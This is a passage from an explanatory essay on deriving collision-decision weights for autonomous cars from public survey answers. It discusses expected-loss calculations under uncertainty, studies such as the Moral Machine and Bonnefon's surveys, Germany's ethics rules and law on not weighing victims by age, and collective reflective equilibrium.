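A multiplicative function still assumes that people's preferences about one kind of harm, including their attitude to risk, stay the same whatever the levels of the other harms. Jamson and colleagues expect most stakeholders to meet this assumption. The respondent who wanted the car to stay in its lane for one adult but swerve for one child violates it, because her preference about the lane depends on who dies.

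In the summary's example, a regulator limits injuries and deaths over a given distance by requiring the average plus two standard deviations to stay below 1.4 injuries and 0.25 deaths. It then uses the model to simulate cars that put different weights on trip time, safety inside the car and safety outside it. When inside safety has a weight of 0.1, cars with a trip-time weight of 0.1 pass, but those with 0.2 or more fail. The regulator therefore recommends weights of 0.1 for trip time, 0.1 for inside safety and 0.8 for outside safety. If a manufacturer raises the weight on inside safety to 0.7, leaving 0.2 for outside safety, its cars fail the simulation and it could be liable after a crash.

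These weights add up to 1, so in the textbook version of the formula the extra term would vanish. The example is more useful for checking weights than for finding them, because it tests whether a car meets a safety limit, not whether anyone endorses its trade-offs. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021), which applies expected utility to deciding when a car should hand control to its driver, is similarly cautious. It suggests that trolley-problem studies can inform the structure of the utility function, but calls it doubtful that people will ever agree on a car's morality.

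### Staying in lane

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, with 1,638 participants, that included probabilities in the questions. In the first, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a car. The car can brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or brake while swerving and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' press release *To Crash or Swerve?*, this experiment had 872 participants, and the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. The chance of hitting the bystander was 50 per cent in the "risk" condition and unknown in the "uncertainty" condition.

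Nobody chose to swerve when staying carried a 20 per cent risk and swerving a 50 per cent risk. When both risks were 50 per cent, people still found staying more acceptable. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see staying and braking as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected loss.

Those people may still accept expected-loss reasoning but count leaving the lane as a loss in itself. At the balance point of the first respondent's triangle, an adult's death scores 1 and leaving the lane scores ⅓. If any collision is fatal, and the chance of hitting an adult is 80 per cent for staying and 50 per cent for swerving, then staying scores 0.8 and swerving scores 0.83 (0.5 + ⅓). The car stays because that has the lower expected loss, although staying is more likely to kill someone. With a lane weight below 0.3, it would swerve.

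When the risk to the bystander was unknown, about 70 per cent of participants preferred the car to stay on course, and the stated risk to the pedestrian affected preferences less than in the risk condition. If everyone had treated the unknown risk as 50 per cent, the two conditions should have produced similar answers. Participants may have assumed that the risk on the pavement was higher than that, or may have thought that a car shouldn't swerve towards a danger it can't estimate. A function based on expected loss needs a probability for this risk, so the builder has to choose one without an estimate from the respondents.

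The second experiment asked 766 people to judge the car after they knew the outcome. If the car had stayed in its lane, a collision made no difference to their view of what it should do. If it had swerved, about 40 per cent favoured swerving when nobody was hit, but fewer than 20 per cent did when somebody was. Weights learned from public reactions to real crashes would therefore tend to exaggerate people's objection to swerving, so it is better to ask people before they know what happened.

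Staying in lane may be a poor guide to ordinary driving, where a car constantly shifts risk between road users by moving closer to one and farther from another. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) used interactive pictures of such situations in a representative German survey. Respondents preferred manoeuvres that differed significantly from those that would merely avoid collisions, and they were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users.

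### A child or an adult?

It may also be uncertain who is in front of the car. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* questions whether a self-driving car could distinguish a young girl from an old lady, or a single pedestrian from a crowd of schoolchildren. Its abstract (2019) concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky option, partly because information is limited.

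Expected loss can handle this kind of uncertainty the same way it handles uncertain injuries. Suppose staying will kill one person, who is a child with probability *q* and otherwise an adult, and swerving will kill one adult. Staying scores 1 + *q*(*c* − 1) and swerving scores 1 + *s*, so the car should swerve when *q* is greater than *s*/(*c* − 1). With the balance-point weights, *c* = 2 and *s* = ⅓, the threshold is one-third.

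Giving the function only the most likely description of each person is simpler, but it can reverse the decision. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the person ahead is a child, the most likely description is "adult", and the car stays. Expected loss is 1.4 for staying and 1.33 for swerving, so the car swerves. The respondent's answers don't favour either choice. She would stay for an adult and swerve for a child, but the chance of a child needed to make the car swerve could be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, depending on which weights in her triangle are used.

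A small chance of a very bad outcome can also dominate the total. If a blurred shape ahead has a 10 per cent chance of being five children and is otherwise one adult, staying scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Swerving into an adult the car can see clearly scores 1, so the car would swerve, even though the shape is probably just one adult. This result assumes that a fifth child's death counts as much as the first and that the 10 per cent is accurate. If the true frequency were 1 per cent, the expected loss of staying would be 1.09, and a system that reported 10 per cent would overestimate it even with good weights.

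The respondent might also want the car to ignore age unless it is at least 95 per cent sure. Suppose the car must choose between killing an adult and killing someone who has a 50 per cent chance of being a child, and must leave its lane either way. She would call that a tie, but minimising expected loss would spare the possible child at any probability above zero. Her rule violates independence, so no choice of *c* and *s* can reproduce it. The builder could discover such a rule only by asking questions in which the car is uncertain about age.

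## Whether stated answers should decide

A function that reproduces everybody's answers and handles risk the way they would want can still be a bad guide for a car. The respondents may be wrong about who should die, or they may have answered a different question from the one the car faces. Anyone who wants to use the function needs an argument for letting their answers decide what the car does.

Part of the argument for letting stated answers decide is that there is nothing better to go by. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that philosophers have no agreed theory for engineers to program instead. In the trolley problem, utilitarians, who aim for the best total result, think the bystander must divert the trolley so that it kills one person rather than five. Some deontologists, who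 hold that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, think this is wrong. Strict egalitarians should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people an equal chance of surviving. Officials free to choose a theory might pick one that matched their existing views.

Savulescu and colleagues also appeal to legitimacy, arguing that the public should help shape policy in a liberal democracy. They count public support as a reason for a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it. But visiting a website is a weak form of participation. Moral Machine users chose to take part and weren't voting on any policy, and averaging their weights can leave minorities with very little influence.

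Combining many people's answers can also cancel out individual mistakes, provided that the mistakes are independent and each person is more likely to be right than wrong. Conitzer and colleagues raised this possibility when they proposed combining many people's moral views, and the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 2 per cent if each person's chance is only 40 per cent. When the wording of a question pushes everyone the same way, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, a larger sample only measures the distorted answer more precisely.

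### What people prefer and what is right

Facts about people's preferences can't by themselves show what a car ought to do. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) accuse some AI designers of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what is right solely from how things are. Their example is the argument that few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical.

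A builder could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect human preferences. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject that premise, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. If the builder keeps such behaviour out of the data, the machine's ethics come from the builder's own principles, which the builder then has to justify.

They apply this to the Moral Machine, where leaving race and ethnicity out of the dilemmas was already an ethical choice. In their view, the resulting weights don't describe a culture's values accurately, because they omit its racial bias, and have no ethical grounding, because nobody has evaluated the other preferences. They also doubt that the system of Noothigattu and colleagues, or any other way of adding up preferences, can avoid the fallacy. The "utility" in such a system measures only what people prefer,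 perhaps out of prejudice, whereas the utility utilitarians want to maximise is something valuable in itself, such as happiness.

The objection refutes the view that an outcome is right because most people chose it, but not the more modest argument that public support counts in a policy's favor when reasonable people disagree and somebody has to decide. This second argument has an explicit ethical premise.

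Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, similarly defend surveys against the philosopher John Harris, who compared the Moral Machine to settling whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. They agree that majorities can be wrong but say the same of moral philosophers, citing a study that found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's judgments less sensitive to the order or framing of cases. They add that on a relativist view, the truth of a moral judgment depends partly on what a group believes. On that view, a survey would be much better evidence about morality than about the shape of the Earth.

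Kim, Donaldson and Hooker would still use surveys, but only to supply the facts needed to apply ethical principles. For example, pushing into a busy road without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it but can be acceptable where everyone allows for it, so an engineer needs to know what local drivers expect.

In another of their examples, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car with another close behind it. Braking hard might cause a crash, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. They conclude that respect for others' autonomy requires braking, and that there is little point in asking drivers what they think. The principle settles this case because only one option is certain to hurt someone. In the respondent's dilemmas somebody dies whatever the car does, so the principle rules out both options and the builder still needs a way to choose.

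### Features that should not count

Some preferences may be too objectionable to use, however many people hold them. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, which rules out using the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the Moral Machine data.

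The commission based its position on human dignity and cited a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save others. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (2019), von Ungern-Sternberg explains the related worry that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more. A survey can't resolve this worry, since finding that the public values some lives more would only confirm it.

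The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should count than whether their age should. Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everybody's interest beforehand, when nobody knows who will be harmed. The same reasoning would justify programming a car to minimise deaths if this lowered the risk for every road user equally. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different if everyone involved were already in imminent danger, and reported that its members had not reached full agreement.

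The case for following public opinion is stronger where experts disagree. Paulo and colleagues quote Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, who thought it unfortunate that citizens had no opportunity to tell the commission their preferences. It isn't clear that all citizens would have disagreed with the commission about age, since 61 per cent of participants in one of Bigman and Gray's studies chose to treat young and old equally when given that option.

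Part of Rule 9 is now law. The German government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Four years later, parliament amended the Road Traffic Act. Kleemann and Arzt explain in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* (2021) that the amendment is meant to provide a legal framework for level 4 vehicles, which can do all the driving under defined conditions.

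Section 1e of the amended act requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban and also forbid treating the lives of people outside the vehicle as less important than those inside.

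A function that gives children and adults different weights would therefore break the German rule. The act doesn't settle whether a car may kill one person to save several, and in 2024 Paulo and colleagues still described German regulation of dilemmas as ambiguous.

### One car for others and another for yourself

People may also endorse a function that they wouldn't want in their own car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

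The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative in the car, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the moral scale. Bonnefon and colleagues also asked how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. But the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 for one that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

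In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different algorithms. One algorithm would kill its own passenger to save ten people. It got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as an algorithm for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

Suppose a pedestrian's death counts as 1. A person who would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians gives the passenger's death a weight below 10. Someone who wants the car to protect its passenger even if 20 pedestrians die gives it a weight above 20, so no single weight fits both attitudes.

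*MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (Furey and Hill, 2020) attributes the conflict to the choice of examples. Most people agree that you may let a trolley kill five strangers rather than divert it towards your own four children, so protecting your family need not be immoral. This is a good reason not to equate morality with minimising deaths, but it doesn't account for the survey results, because participants who pictured a relative in the car still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral. They may have thought it admirable but not compulsory, a distinction that neither a rating scale nor a forced choice can capture.

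Letting owners choose their own settings would avoid the conflict between which cars people approve of and which they would buy. Savulescu and colleagues reject this option because owners would program their cars to save themselves and their families. The researchers would rather have the law set the policy, and would accept incentives or even coercion to get people to use it.

Bonnefon and colleagues found little support for a law requiring autonomous cars to minimise casualties. In their last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. They warn that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays safer cars.

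That could easily happen, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving, automated cars would prevent 90 per cent of the deaths in the driving they replace, and half of all driving is automated. There would then be 550 deaths a year, 50 of them involving automated cars. If a policy of minimising casualties prevented a tenth of those 50, the total would fall to 545. But if the policy also reduced the automated share of driving from 50 to 49 per cent, the total would rise to about 554.

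It is unclear whether buyers would really be put off, because the surveys date from 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in such a car, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that attitudes may change. A builder can at least separate the question of which car people would buy from the question of which rule all cars should follow. If the function is meant for every car, respondents should choose a rule for every car, without knowing whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian.

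### Asking directly and indirectly

Even a question about a general policy can be ambiguous, because respondents may report what they think society wants. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) tested this in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* with 529 people, mostly university students in seven countries. They studied whether people accept ethical decisions by machines, not which victims a car should spare.

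In the indirect part, participants saw crashes in which a driver had already chosen whom to hit, and rated each decision from one to five stars. The researchers told some that the driver was human and others that it was an AI. The AI's decisions got about 0.1 stars more on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the direct part, participants rated the statement that it is acceptable to let experienced drivers, or autonomous cars, make ethical decisions. The statement about autonomous cars got about 0.7 stars less.

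The direct question had three versions. In the plain version, the gap between humans and machines was 0.80 stars. When the question asked for a personal opinion "regardless of what society may think", the gap shrank by 0.42 stars, but asking what society would accept increased it by only 0.02. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko treat an answer to the plain question as a mixture of the respondent's own view, with weight 1 − λ, and their belief about society's view, with weight λ. They then estimate

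λ = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.02) ≈ 0.96

which would mean that people answered the plain question almost entirely on society's behalf. The estimate is imprecise, but it is significantly above zero.

Part of the gap remained even when people gave their personal opinion. The two methods also measure different things, since someone can approve of most of a machine's decisions and still not want to give it the authority to make them. The large λ is the more worrying result for a builder. If respondents are guessing what others think, their answers aren't independent, and no amount of averaging will remove a common misconception about public opinion. The Moral Machine's question, "What should the self-driving car do?", doesn't specify whose view respondents should give.

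### How often a car has to choose

Whether stated answers should decide may not matter much, because crashes rarely look like the dilemmas in a questionnaire. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that a car is unlikely ever to make one isolated choice between two known outcomes. She expects cars to use something like a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the car has only probabilities for what is around it and picks each action for the reward it expects over a series of later steps. To teach such a system to handle trolley cases, engineers would have to decide which choice was right and then put the system through hundreds or thousands of cases.

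Furey and Hill add that human error causes most accidents today. They expect automated cars to save far more lives than they would lose by choosing wrongly in trolley cases. They also blame the Moral Machine for making such cases seem typical. If they are right, research on sensors and brakes should come before research on dilemmas.

Rare cases still need some rule. Bonnefon and colleagues note that even unlikely events will happen once there are millions of automated cars. Roff reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin defends trolley cases for isolating assumptions, such as whether numbers matter. Somebody also has to set the rewards for a car that plans its actions by expected reward, and Roff agrees that these choices need scrutiny.

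Her argument does mean that engineers can't copy the weights from a questionnaire into a car unchanged. The respondent's lane weight at the balance point of her triangle is ⅓ of an adult's death, and it applies once per crash. If a car evaluates its position ten times a second and adds the lane weight each time, two seconds outside the lane count as 20 × ⅓, or about 6.7 adult deaths. The car would then hit six adults rather than move into an empty lane for two seconds.

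### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues propose a position between obeying surveys and ignoring them, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Ordinary reflective equilibrium works on one person's judgments, but in this version officials compare the public's judgments with several competing ethical theories. The aim is to set policy for one technology, so nobody has to settle which theory is true.

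Researchers first check that respondents understood the question and had time to think, that changes in wording or order don't alter the results, and that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. Citizens' juries can then discuss the results, before policymakers and experts look for policies that fit both the public's views and a range of ethical theories. A preference that conflicts with every reasonable theory should not shape policy, even if it has wide support. When a preference fits some theories but conflicts with others, Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for deciding.

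They try the method on four preferences. The first three come from the Moral Machine and the last from a separate study.

| Public preference | Kantian equal treatment | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | no | yes | yes | keep |
| Save the young | no | yes | probably, if the age gap is large | discuss further |
| Save women | no | no | no | reject |
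| Save people without disabilities | no | depends on how disability affects wellbeing | perhaps, for very severe disabilities | discuss further |

Contractualism here means choosing a rule without knowing which of the people involved you will be. In a study of choices between infants, participants usually favoured the one who would live much longer, but many preferred a coin toss when the difference was small, such as 40 years of life versus 41. Additive weights can't represent this pattern, just as they can't represent the kidney interviewees' answers, which ignored small differences.

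Savulescu and colleagues seem too lenient in screening the Moral Machine data. They acknowledge that the site's users chose to take part and many were young men, but they are reassured that no demographic group reversed any of the main preferences. People who visit such a site may still differ from people who don't. Savulescu and colleagues also take the similar results for pictures and written descriptions as evidence against framing effects, although adding an equal-treatment option changes many answers.

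Savulescu and colleagues also double count public opinion to some extent, once as a preference and again in choosing the theories used to test that preference. They discount the Kantian view on numbers partly because it conflicts so sharply with public opinion, and when theories disagree, they suggest weighting them by how well they capture the public's views. A builder who wants an independent check should choose the theories before looking at the survey.

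### What would change in the function

The table shows how such a process could change the function built from the first respondent's four answers, comparing her weights at the balance point with three possible restrictions. The first caps a child's death at 1.5 adult deaths. The second ignores age, as German law requires. The third also forbids the car to swerve into anyone, on the assumption that the people in the other lane are uninvolved. This is one reading of the last part of Rule 9, which says that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

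| If the car stays | If the car swerves | Her weights | Child capped at 1.5 | Age ignored | No swerving into anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one adult dies | one adult dies | stay | stay | stay | stay |
| two adults die | one adult dies | swerve | swerve | swerve | stay |
| one child dies | one adult dies | swerve | swerve | stay | stay |
| three adults die | one child dies | swerve | swerve | swerve | stay |
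| two adults die | one child dies | stay | swerve | swerve | stay |

The cap is compatible with all four of her answers (the first four rows). It also settles the dilemma in the last row, which her answers left open. Every point of her triangle with *c* at or below 1.5 has *c* + *s* below 2, so the car swerves and kills the child. The people who set the cap made that decision, and the builder shouldn't present it as hers.

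A builder who ignores age overrules answer 3 and must also remove it from the data. With the ages hidden, answer 3 looks like a choice to swerve when one person dies either way, which is the opposite of answer 1. A logit model fitted to all four answers would then push the lane weight towards zero, so her wish to protect a child would cancel out her reluctance to swerve. It would be better to ask her new questions that don't mention age.

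The ban on swerving into anyone is easier to write as a separate rule than as a weight. If age is ignored and at most ten people can die, any lane weight above 9 has the same effect, but calling such a weight an estimate of what she thinks would be misleading.

Removing a feature from the list doesn't always remove its influence, because body height or a nearby school can stand in for age. Savulescu and colleagues recommend collecting the decisions that cars make and auditing them against ethical theories. Engineers can start auditing before any crash by running pairs of simulated dilemmas that differ only in the victims' ages and checking that the car makes the same choice in both.
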